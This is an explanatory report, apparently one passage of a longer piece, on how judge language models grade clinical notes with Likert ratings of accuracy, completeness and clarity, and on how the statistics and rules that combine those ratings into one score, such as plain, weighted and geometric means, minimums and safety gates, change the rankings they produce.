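# Grading long clinical texts with a judge model: Likert ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity, and how they become one score

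## What does it mean to grade a clinical text with a rubric?

Rubric grading is a way to judge text written by a language model. In medicine, the text may be a visit note, a discharge summary or an answer to a patient's question. A second language model, the judge model, reads the text and grades it using a rubric (written instructions that say what to grade and what each grade means). The judge often gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, which a short formula combines into one number. Developers use that number to rank systems and can also use it to train a model.

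In *ACI-BENCH*, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) published 207 role-played conversations between doctors and patients, each with a clinical note. In one, the doctor first mentions the patient's right knee, and the patient corrects this to the left. The knee gives out now and then, less than once a day. The team had several models write the note. A summarizer the team had trained on other notes from the collection put "Right knee pain" at the top and went on to the patient's travel plans. GPT-4 wrote "left knee" and described the knee giving way, but it gave the patient's age as 65, while the human-checked note has 34.

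To judge whether either note is good, a grader has to weigh its faults. The wrong knee is a serious fault whatever else the note gets right, but the wrong age is harder to weigh. Yim and colleagues left names and ages in the human-checked notes even where nobody had spoken them, so GPT-4 may have had no age to go on and made one up. Newer models have long since replaced both systems, but graders still have to weigh faults in the same way.

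### Why comparing words does not settle it

Some medical questions have one right answer, so a program can grade them by exact match, without a rubric. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a patient's HAS-BLED score, a number that doctors use to estimate bleeding risk. The right answer was "4", which GPT-4o gave, while a small Qwen model answered "3". Visit notes are much longer, averaging nearly 500 words in *ACI-BENCH*. Two competent doctors would never write the same note, so exact match would mark both notes wrong.

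The older way around this problem is to count shared words. ROUGE, a family of measures from research on automatic summaries, compares a text with a reference answer that someone has accepted as good. ROUGE-1 counts single words in common, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. To see the trouble with this method, suppose the reference is "Start metoprolol 25 mg twice daily".

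| Model's sentence | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start metoprolol 250 mg twice daily | 5 | 0.83 |
| Begin metoprolol 25 mg every 12 hours | 3 | 0.46 |

The score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two sentences being compared. The first sentence gives ten times the correct dose and scores 0.83, but the second is correct and scores 0.46. In a note of 500 words, the same dosing error would lower the score by about 0.002.

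BERTScore is designed to compare meaning as well as wording. It turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, pairs it with the closest word in the other text, and averages the similarities. This helps it match synonyms such as "begin" and "start", but it is much less useful for telling "25" from "250", which tend to get similar lists because both are numbers in the same position in the same sentence. Stanford HAI raises a similar concern about a single added or missing "fever". It also found that BERTScore hardly separated six models of very different sizes, with a gap of under 0.07 between best and worst on 10 of 12 collections.

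The knee notes come from a study whose results show these failures. On the main test set, the summarizer that wrote "right knee" had the highest ROUGE scores of any system, with 48.6 on ROUGE-L against 46.0 for GPT-4. Yim and colleagues also included a baseline that copied the note of another patient whose conversation looked similar. In three of the four sections of the note, a version of this baseline had the highest BERTScore. For the assessment and plan, it scored 70.4 against 64.3 for GPT-4. On a count of shared medical concepts for the same section, GPT-4 scored higher, with 42.4 against 24.7 for the baseline.

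Comparisons with doctors' opinions support this. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) compared four such measures with physicians' preferences and found correlations of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. The test was indirect, since the measures capture how similar two summaries are, while the physicians judged which was better. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had clinicians correct notes and list the errors. A count of the character changes needed to turn one text into the other tracked the clinicians' findings about as well as BERTScore did, if not better.

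The main reason not to leave the grading to clinicians is the time it takes. Moramarco and colleagues needed about 30 hours from each of five doctors, spread over eight weeks, to cover 57 consultations of roughly ten minutes each.

### The parts of a rubric grade

A judge model is meant to do some of that reading. Its rubric may list several dimensions, which are qualities the judge rates separately, such as accuracy. The judge gives each dimension a Likert rating, a whole number on a short ordered scale such as 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4's knee note might get 3 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity. A composite score combines these ratings into one number, such as their average, 4. A jury is a group of judge models that rate the same text and whose ratings are combined.

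A rubric can also be a checklist of criteria. Each criterion is a single statement that a text either meets or does not meet, such as "The note names the left knee as the painful one." Checklists are often written for one question, as in HealthBench, a test of health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria.

Many rubrics also give the judge a reference answer, which helps but may be wrong or incomplete. Moramarco and colleagues included the consulting doctor's own note among the generated ones without telling the evaluators, who found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per doctor's note. Their lead clinician reviewed two of these notes. He agreed with the complaints about one but found no fault in the other, because the supposed errors were conclusions that the consulting doctor had reasonably drawn.

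In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. If the reward is a judge model's composite score, training reinforces whatever raises that score, including features of the text that don't help the patient.

### Where accuracy, completeness and clarity come from

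Clinicians were grading each other's notes well before language models wrote any. In *Preliminary Development of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument*, Stetson, Morrison and colleagues (2008) collected the adjectives that clinicians use for good documentation, then had physicians and nurse practitioners rate the importance of each one in admission, progress and discharge notes. A shorter, nine-item version, the PDQI-9, followed. In its validation study, *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (accepted in 2012, online since 2017), two groups of physicians used it on the same three kinds of note.

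The nine items are up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. Each gets a mark from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, which applied the instrument to notes from the US veterans' health system, quotes the description of an accurate note: "The note is true. It is free of incorrect information." A thorough note documents every issue of importance to the patient. "Accurate" and "thorough" correspond to accuracy and completeness, and "organized" and "comprehensible" together come close to clarity. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes adding the nine marks to get a composite score between 9 and 45.

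Researchers who tested early note-writing systems mostly used fewer scales, and long lists of criteria can be hard for raters to use. Moramarco and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which three experts rated each note on 30 criteria and found the list too difficult and detailed. They also mention a 2019 study in which one expert rated 100 notes for readability, accuracy and completeness, which are nearly the same three scales discussed in this report.

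Van Veen and colleagues used a slightly different rubric in 2023. Ten physicians compared two summaries, one by a medical expert and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which. They used a five-point scale to say which was more complete, which contained less false information and which had less unimportant material. These ratings of completeness, correctness and conciseness expressed a preference between two texts, whereas a judge model that gives one note a 4 is scoring that note by itself.

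This line of work began using judge models in 2025. In February, Stanford HAI still scored free text by overlap and similarity, and deferred judge models until someone had shown that they could be trusted in medicine. Later that year, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), reporting on the same project, MedHELM, had judge models rate accuracy (factual correctness and adherence to medical guidelines), completeness (thoroughness in addressing every aspect of the query) and clarity (organization, readability and easy language). They credit the three dimensions to Van Veen and colleagues, who used conciseness rather than clarity. A padded note can be well organized and readable, so none of the three dimensions directly measures superfluous material.

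Clinicians still use the longer instrument, the PDQI-9. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* had them grade notes on eight of its nine items, dropping "up-to-date" as irrelevant. But the instrument does not suit every setting. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, cites an emergency medicine study in which the PDQI-9 could not adequately distinguish between scribes' notes.

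### Measuring agreement

Before anyone relies on a judge model, its ratings need comparing with clinicians' ratings of the same texts. Researchers do this with several different statistics, and one set of invented ratings can give quite different figures on each. Take four notes:

| Note | Clinician | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

Rank correlation depends only on order. The clinician puts the notes in the order A, B, C, D from worst to best, and the judge puts them in the order A, C, B, D. Spearman's version uses the difference in rank for each note (0, 1, 1, 0). The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. The judge's leniency, a full point on average, has no effect on the result. Ignoring such differences is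 sometimes the aim. Moramarco and colleagues ranked the times that doctors took to correct notes so that a slow editor and a fast one would count as agreeing if both found the same note harder.

Weighted kappa does penalize leniency. It compares the gaps between the two ratings of each note with the gaps expected by chance. With the usual squared weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The squared gaps here are 1, 4, 0 and 1, which average 1.5. The average expected by chance is 3.5, found by pairing every clinician rating with every judge rating. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

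The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the notes. Bedi and colleagues use a version that subtracts the leftover disagreement from the variation between notes, then divides by the variation between notes. For the four notes, the variation between notes is 3 and the leftover disagreement is 1/3, so the ICC is (3 − 1/3) / 3 = 0.89. This figure applies to the average of the two raters' scores and ignores any constant gap between them. Another version, which applies to a single rater and counts the gap as error, gives 0.64 for the same eight ratings. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. It also depends on the texts. If all the notes are about equally good, the ICC falls even when the raters differ no more than before, because there is little variation between notes.

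AUC applies when the clinician's verdict is simply good or bad. Say that notes rated 3 or more by the clinician are acceptable, which makes C and D good and A and B bad. There are four ways to pair a good note with a bad one, and the judge scores the good one higher in three of them. It goes wrong only with C and B. The AUC is 3/4, or 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. (A tie counts as half.)

These figures mean little without knowing how well clinicians agree with each other, which varies a lot. Physicians using the PDQI-9 reached an ICC of 0.83 in its validation study. The five doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues agreed far less when they counted omissions. They reached 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure where 1 is again perfect and the usual minimum is 0.667. Some of them document everything and others only the essentials, so they disagreed about what was missing.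 A judge model's completeness rating has to match opinions that differ this much.

### What an average of ratings assumes

Likert ratings are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but those two steps aren't necessarily the same size. On accuracy, the step from 5 to 4 might be a misspelled name, while the step from 3 to 2 might be the difference between a harmless error and naming the wrong knee. Averaging the ratings treats all the steps as equal.

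The numbers assigned to the grades can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system X gets accuracy ratings of 2 and 5 on two notes, and system Y gets 3 and 3. X averages 3.5 and Y averages 3. A clinician who thinks anything below 3 is close to useless might renumber the scale so that a 2 becomes 1, a 3 becomes 4 and a 5 stays at 5. The grades are still in the same order, but X now averages 3 and Y averages 4.

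Papers summarize these ratings differently. *Medical Student Note Quality on a Pediatrics Core Clerkship Differs by Service* reports PDQI-9 ratings as medians and compares groups with a rank-based test, methods that rely on the order of the ratings. This loses detail, since most of its medians are 4. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* reports decimals, such as 3.82 and 3.88 for overall quality. But both papers add the items into a total, which makes the same assumption as averaging.

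The assumption is often tolerable, particularly when two systems are far apart or one beats the other at every grade. It also affects agreement statistics. The clinician's renumbering would leave rank correlation and AUC unchanged, but it would generally change weighted kappa and the ICC, which depend on the distances between ratings.

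## How does a judge model produce a Likert rating?

A judge model produces a rating as it does any other text, by continuing a prompt one small piece at a time. The number depends on what the prompt contains and on how a program reads the reply. MedHELM is a convenient example because Bedi and colleagues printed one of their judge prompts in full in their May 2025 preprint. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues), the version published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, kept the same protocol.

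### The prompt

MedHELM consists of benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. Thirteen of them require free-text answers, which judge models grade. The judge prompts follow a common pattern, adapted to each benchmark. The printed example is for ACI-Bench, the collection that includes the knee conversation.

The prompt first gives the judge the role of a medical expert evaluating a generated note. It then provides the doctor-patient conversation, the generated note and a reference note, each between labelled tags. The judge has to check the generated note against the conversation and compare it with the reference "when needed". It rates each dimension from 1 to 5 and briefly justifies each rating.

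The questions in this prompt are narrower than the team's general definitions of the three dimensions:

| Dimension | General definition | What the ACI-Bench prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual correctness and adherence to medical guidelines | Is the clinical information correct, going by the conversation? |
| Completeness | Thoroughness in addressing every aspect of the query | Does the note have all the important medical details from the conversation? |
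| Clarity | Organization, readability and easy language | Is the note clear, and in a standard format for clinicians? |

These differences in definition can change a rating. Suppose the doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a common cold, and the note records it. The note matches the conversation, but the prescription goes against medical guidelines, and the general definition of accuracy includes agreement with them. A clarity rating can change too if the note says "Pt c/o L knee giving way", which is ordinary shorthand among clinicians but not easy language.

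In one benchmark, NoteExtract, the judges rate structure instead of completeness because the models being tested rearrange a health worker's care plan into a set format.

Only the ends of the scale have labels, 1 for very poor and 5 for excellent, so the judge has to infer what separates a 2 from a 3. For example, GPT-4's knee note got the patient's age wrong, and the prompt doesn't specify whether that error should lower the rating by one point or three.

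### The reply

The judge has to reply in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. For GPT-4's knee note, the reply might look like this (the ratings and explanations are invented):

```
{"accuracy": {"score": 3, "explanation": "Age is 65 here but 34 in the reference."},
 "completeness": {"score": 4, "explanation": "Omits how often the knee gives way."},
 "clarity": {"score": 5, "explanation": "Usual headings, short sentences."}}
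```

A language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends only on the prompt and what the model has already written. The judge writes the 3 for accuracy before it writes a word about the patient's age, so the explanation cannot inform the score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that when a judge model explains a rating it has already given, the explanation depends on that rating and doesn't reflect the others it might have given. They suggest having the judge write several explanations, each starting from a different rating.

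An explanation in this position can still help a clinician find an error, since anyone can check whether the age is wrong. But it is weak evidence of why the judge chose 3 rather than 2.

The judge writes its explanation for accuracy before it rates completeness and clarity, so the explanation may influence those ratings. For example, if the explanation points out a wrong age, that sentence is part of the judge's input when it rates the other two dimensions.

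Bedi and colleagues decided against chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because they wanted to balance reliability against running time. But their judges already have to explain each score, so moving the explanation before the score would add little running time.

### From probabilities to a number

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is usually one token. When the judge reaches the point where the accuracy score belongs, it gives every token it knows a raw number called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. To get a probability for each rating, a program can take the logits of the five tokens "1" to "5" and apply the softmax function:

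p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + exp(z_4) + exp(z_5)]

Here z_k is the logit for rating k, and the five probabilities add up to 1. Take two invented notes:

| Rating | Probability for note A | Probability for note B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| **Likeliest rating** | **4** | **4** |
| **Mean rating** | **3.75** | **4.28** |

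The usual method is to take the number the judge writes. At a temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most likely token, the judge gives both notes a 4. The other method is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For note A, that is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.75. The mean separates the two notes because the judge put more probability on a 5 for note B and more on low ratings for note A.

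The probability-weighted mean assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, as any average of Likert ratings does. Using the most likely rating avoids this assumption. The mean also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

MedHELM uses the ratings that the judges write. Its final score is the average of nine ratings, from three judges on three dimensions, so it can take 37 different values between 1 and 5. Averaging restores some of the detail lost by using whole numbers, but this detail comes from differences between judges and dimensions rather than from a single judge's uncertainty about a rating.

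A program also needs a rule for judge replies that contain no usable number. Wang and colleagues gave the text the lowest rating in such cases, which penalized it for the judge's formatting errors.

### Which number is better?

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on general chat answers, so their results are only indirect evidence for clinical text. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired answers in which people had marked one answer in each pair as better. In the set-up closest to MedHELM's, the judge rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. The judge earned a point if it gave the better answer the higher rating and half a point if it rated both the same. The judges were a slightly later version of GPT-4o than the one on MedHELM's jury and three much smaller open models. Each judge did the task twice, once giving only a rating and once writing a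 short explanation first.

Accuracy on RewardBench for two of the judges was as follows:

| Judge | Short explanation first? | Likeliest rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Across all judges, test sets and set-ups, the mean was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties account for most of this advantage. When GPT-4o rated without an explanation, its most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. The mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, while a tie counts as 50%. This 22-point difference on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, nearly all of the 4-point gap in the table.

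A finer scale did not reduce ties when the most likely rating was used as the score. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% of pairs and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. With the mean rounded to the nearest whole number on the same scale, only 3% of pairs tied.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to clinical notes. GPT-4o gained most from the mean on the reasoning part of RewardBench, at 7.7 points without an explanation, and gained between 1 and 5 points on the other three parts. The test also measured only whether the judge could pick the better of two answers, and a judge that does this well can still give a poor note a 4.

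Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the probabilities spread below it. This lowers note A's score from 3.75 to 2.87, because the judge assigned some probability to ratings of 1 and 2, but lowers note B's only from 4.28 to 3.76. The method may suit clinical notes, where a small chance of a serious error matters more than a small chance of excellence. On chat answers, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.4%.

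### Explaining before scoring

Wang and colleagues found that having the judge write an explanation before giving a number often made ratings worse, at least when they used the mean. Leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons in which the judge assigned scores.

They attribute this to a loss of useful uncertainty. Once the judge has written an explanation that follows one line of reasoning, its probabilities concentrate on the rating that fits. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. With an explanation, the mean is therefore close to the most likely rating and adds little information.

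However, the explanation harmed the small judges almost exclusively. With the mean, leaving it out raised their accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 to 10.6 points, but raised GPT-4o's by only 0.6 points. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did slightly better with the explanation (83.6%) than without it (83.2%).

Protocols like MedHELM's use the number the judge writes, so the relevant results are those based on the judge's likeliest rating. In those results, explaining first improved GPT-4o's accuracy by about one point on each collection. This small gain slightly favours putting the explanation before the score, but it comes from another kind of text. Wang and colleagues also tried only one prompt for each set-up, and they asked for a short explanation, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason at length before answering.

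### One call or three

MedHELM gets all three ratings from a single reply. With a separate call for each dimension, a jury of three would need nine calls per note instead of three, and each call would include the whole conversation.

The case for separate calls is that a judge's earlier ratings can affect its later ones. In one set-up, Wang and colleagues had the judge score two answers in the same reply, and they point out that the second score depended on the first. Recovering the full set of probabilities would have meant trying every possible first score and seeing what the judge wrote next. The same problem arises when a completeness rating follows an accuracy rating in the same reply. If the judge happens to write a 2 for accuracy rather than a 3, its completeness rating for the same note may change too.

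Asking all three questions in one call may also help the judge keep them apart, for instance by counting a missing drug under completeness and not again under accuracy. Bedi and colleagues report no comparison of the two designs, so their results don't show which comes closer to clinicians' ratings.

### With or without a reference

When a reference note in ACI-Bench gives an age that nobody mentioned in the conversation, a generated note that omits the age is complete if judged against the conversation but incomplete if judged against the reference. The words "when needed" let the judge decide which of the two to use.

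Bedi and colleagues found a similar fault in MIMIC-RRS, a benchmark where models summarize the findings of radiology reports. Some references contained information from the patient's record that the models weren't given. To see how much this mattered, the team had GPT-4o mini flag unreasonable references in five benchmarks. It flagged fewer than 5% of the references in three benchmarks. In the other two, the jury's average scores were similar for flagged and unflagged references, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

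Bedi and colleagues credit this stability to the instruction to use the reference only when needed. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the judges mostly ignored the references, even good ones, or if GPT-4o mini had flagged the wrong ones. Grading the same answers without a reference would help distinguish these explanations, but the team does not report such a test.

### Describing every level

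An anchored scale describes each level instead of only the ends. For the accuracy of a visit note, the descriptions might be:

- 5: no errors
- 4: errors that would not affect care, such as a misspelled name
- 3: an error that a reader would have to check, such as a wrong age
- 2: an error that could delay or complicate care
- 1: an error that could cause serious harm, such as the wrong knee before an operation

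Whoever writes the anchor descriptions decides in advance how to weigh a wrong age against a wrong knee, and clinicians can debate that decision before grading starts. MedHELM's scale leaves this weighting to each judge model, so two judges may weigh the same errors differently. Anchors don't make the steps between ratings equal, and they don't help much with a note that has six small errors and no large one. They also need rewriting for other kinds of text, such as answers to patients' questions, which can go wrong in different ways. The MedHELM preprint doesn't compare its scale with an anchored one.

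### Asking the same judge again

When a service doesn't return the probabilities, averaging the ratings from repeated calls gives an estimate of the mean. This only works at a temperature above 0, since at 0 the judge should write the same number every time. At a temperature of 1, each call draws a rating according to the probabilities, so the judge would give note A a 4 in about 45% of calls and a 1 in about 5%.

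Averaging repeated ratings takes many calls to the judge model. For note A, a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.09 points. The average of ten ratings has a standard deviation of 0.34, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 120 calls. If the judge model outputs its probability for each rating, one call is enough to calculate the same mean.

Running the judge several times may be more useful when it reasons before it scores. Each run can follow a different line of reasoning, so averaging the scores might recover some of the uncertainty that a single explanation removes. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

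### One judge or a jury

MedHELM's jury consists of GPT-4o from OpenAI (May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B from Meta (December 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic (February 2025). Newer models have since replaced all three. Every judge receives the same prompt.

Bedi and colleagues made this choice because models from different companies should have different biases and an odd number of judges reduces ties. Reducing ties matters for juries that vote, but MedHELM averages its ratings, so an even number of judges would work as well.

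The first reason is better, but all three judges are also among the nine models that MedHELM ranks. When GPT-4o writes a note, three of the nine ratings therefore come from GPT-4o itself. If a judge favours its own style, the jury only reduces the effect to a third.

To test whether the choice of judges mattered, Bedi and colleagues (2026) compared seven juries. The correlations between them averaged above 0.85, and on 12 of the 13 benchmarks all seven agreed on the best and the worst model. The article describes the seven as all possible three-judge combinations, but no number of judges gives exactly seven of those. The team probably compared every jury that can be formed from three judges, including single judges and pairs, which makes seven. In that case most of the juries shared members, which would explain some of the agreement.

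The judges differed in how lenient they were. Their average ratings ranged from 3.91 to 4.36 for accuracy, from 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness, and from 4.74 to 4.97 for clarity. If the same jury grades every system, a lenient judge raises all the scores by a similar amount and the ranking may not change. But a system that scores 4.2 with one jury is not necessarily better than a system that scores 4.0 with another.

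A jury also costs more than a single judge. In the preprint's estimates, which assume maximum-length replies, running GPT-4o mini on all the benchmarks cost $39, and having the jury grade its free-text answers cost $766. Grading made up 62% of the $11,739 total for all nine models. Among the judges, Llama 3.3 cost $0.71 per million input or output tokens, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

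## How are accuracy, completeness and clarity combined into one score?

MedHELM uses the simplest rule, a plain mean of its nine ratings. CRFM's *MedHELM*, a guide from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models for people adding their own benchmarks, extends this rule to any rubric. With four criteria and three judges, the score is the mean of 12 ratings. The guide presents this as a way to make all judges and criteria contribute equally. The formula does give them equal weight, but their contributions to the resulting scores are much less equal.

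According to the guide, the program ignores incorrectly formatted judge replies. If it then averages the remaining ratings, the score depends on which judge's reply was ignored. Across the three dimensions, ratings average 4.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.35 for GPT-4o and 4.33 for Llama 3.3. Ignoring Claude's reply would therefore raise a typical score from 4.23 to 4.34 with no change in the text.

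### Converting to a scale from 0 to 1

Many MedHELM benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, which gives a result between 0 and 1. To average those results with the jury's, Bedi and colleagues put the jury's scores on the same scale. There are two obvious ways to do this:

| Mean rating x | (x − 1)/4 | x/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

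The published figures fit the formula (x − 1)/4, where x is the average rating. The judges' average ratings have an overall mean of 4.23, which converts to 0.81 with this formula and 0.85 with x/5. The jury scores in the article's table of results average 0.81.

Both formulas rank the models on a benchmark in the same order, but they affect a model's overall average differently. All 37 benchmarks count equally in that average. Dividing by 5 would raise scores on the 13 jury benchmarks by about 0.04 and shrink the gaps between models on them by a fifth. The public leaderboard shows the original ratings, so a score of 4.0 there corresponds to 0.75 in the article.

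The guide avoids the problem for new rubrics by requiring scales that start at 0, so dividing by the top rating is enough. Such scales may also help judge models agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three scales on general benchmarks, and agreement was best on the 0-to-5 scale.

### Two notes with the same average

Take two new invented notes. Note A has a few small errors and omissions. Note B is thorough and well written, but it gives a dangerous dose of a drug. The three judges rate them as follows:

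| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 |
| Note B | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 |

Each set of ratings adds up to 36, so both notes score 4.0 under MedHELM's rule, even though note A needs only some editing and note B could injure the patient.

Other rules give notes A and B different scores. Each rule below starts from a note's average ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity, which are 3.67, 3.33 and 5 for note A, and 2, 5 and 5 for note B.

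| Rule | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Weighted mean (accuracy 0.6, completeness 0.3, clarity 0.1) | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Lowest dimension | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Geometric mean | 3.94 | 3.68 |
| Safety gate (score of 1 if accuracy averages below 3, otherwise the plain mean) | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Using the median instead would be worse. The middle of the nine ratings is 4 for note A and 5 for note B, so the dangerous note would score higher.

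### Weighted means

Plain and weighted means are compensatory rules: a high rating on one dimension can make up for a low rating on another. The weights determine how much is needed to do so. With equal weights, a point of clarity is worth a point of accuracy. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for clarity, a point of accuracy is worth two points of completeness or six of clarity. Clarity can rise by at most four points on a scale from 1 to 5, so under these weights it can't make up for a full point of accuracy.

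A mean is easy to explain and uses every rating. Random errors by individual judges partly cancel out, and any improvement to a note raises its score. A weighted mean is probably good enough for comparing systems whose notes rarely contain serious errors.

Weights can't keep every dangerous note near the bottom. Note B scores 3.2 with the weights above, while a mediocre note with 3 on every dimension scores 3.0. Note B would score below the mediocre note only if accuracy had a weight of more than two thirds.

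But a heavier weight on accuracy leaves less for the other dimensions. Suppose note C omits the patient's penicillin allergy, and every judge gives it 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 5 for clarity. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it scores 4.1, which is higher than note A's score. An omission can be as dangerous as a false statement, but a low weight on completeness means it barely lowers the score.

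### Taking the lowest dimension

A minimum rule scores a note by its weakest dimension, so notes B and C both get 2. Clear writing can't raise the score of a note that gives a dangerous dose, and developers can also use the score to see which dimension to work on first.

However, under this rule, improving any dimension other than the lowest doesn't raise the score. Note A's lowest dimension is completeness, at 3.33, so correcting every factual error would raise its accuracy from 3.67 to 5 but leave its score at 3.33. The rule also gives a badly organized note rated 2 for clarity the same score as a note rated 2 for accuracy because it contains a dangerous dose.

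Random errors can also pull the lowest score down. Suppose a note deserves 4 on all three dimensions, and each dimension's average rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the three will average about 3.75, because it is usually the dimension the judges happened to underrate most. A note that deserves 3.75 for accuracy and 5 for the other two would score about the same, although its plain mean is much higher.

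If MedHELM used the lowest of the three ratings as the score, that score would often be the completeness rating. Completeness has the lowest average rating from the judges, at 3.66, compared with 4.17 for accuracy and 4.87 for clarity.

### Multiplying the dimensions

The geometric mean multiplies the three dimension averages and takes the cube root. For note B, 2 × 5 × 5 is 50, and the cube root is 3.68. This rule is compensatory too, but a low rating lowers the score more than in a plain mean. Raising a dimension from 2 to 3 multiplies the product by 1.5, while raising it from 4 to 5 multiplies it by only 1.25. A one-point improvement therefore raises the score most in the weakest dimension, though improving the others also raises it.

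Weights can be added as exponents on the ratings. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for clarity, note B drops to 2.89, below the mediocre note's 3.0.

The main objection to multiplying the ratings is that the result depends on where the scale starts. Suppose another note averages 4 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 3 for clarity. If each rating x is first divided by 5, the product is 0.40 for note B and 0.38 for the other note, so note B ranks higher. If each rating is instead converted with (x − 1)/4, the products are 0.25 and 0.28, and note B ranks lower. A plain mean would rank the two notes the same way under either formula. With (x − 1)/4, a 1 for clarity from all three judges also makes the product 0, however accurate the note is.

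### Safety gates

A gate is a condition that a text has to meet before its other qualities count. The gate in the table gives a note the lowest score if its average accuracy rating is below 3. A clinician might similarly treat a note with a dangerous dose as unusable until someone corrects it.

With a gate, though, a small change in one rating can cause a large drop in the score. A note that all three judges rate 3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness and clarity passes the gate and scores 4.33. If one judge changes the accuracy rating to 2, the accuracy average falls to 2.67 and the score drops to 1. Every failed note also gets the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish a system that makes bad errors from one that makes terrible ones. For comparing systems, it may be more useful to report the share of notes that fail and the average score of the rest separately.

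This gate has two other weaknesses. It lets note C through, because a missing allergy lowers completeness rather than accuracy, and it may block a note whose accuracy is low because of many trivial errors. A direct question about safety would work better. The CRFM guide includes one in its demonstration rubric for discharge summaries, where 0 means harmful advice and 5 means completely safe. But the program averages this rating with those for faithfulness, completeness, clarity and conciseness, so a summary that gets 0 for safety and 5 for everything else still scores 4.0 out of 5.

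Averaging over judges can hide a dangerous error before any gate applies. If only one judge notices the wrong dose, the accuracy ratings might be 1, 5 and 5. Their average is 3.67, the same as for note A's ratings of 4, 4 and 3.

One answer is to let any single judge fail a note, but this has a cost. Suppose each judge independently catches 70% of dangerous notes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

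| Who can fail a note | Dangerous notes caught | Safe notes wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 97% | 14% |
| At least two of three judges | 78% | 0.7% |

Judges often miss the same errors, so the first rule would help a real jury less. The better rule depends on how the score is used. If a clinician reviews each failed note, 14% false alarms may be acceptable, but if the score only ranks systems, many of the failures will be noise.

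### Nominal and effective weight

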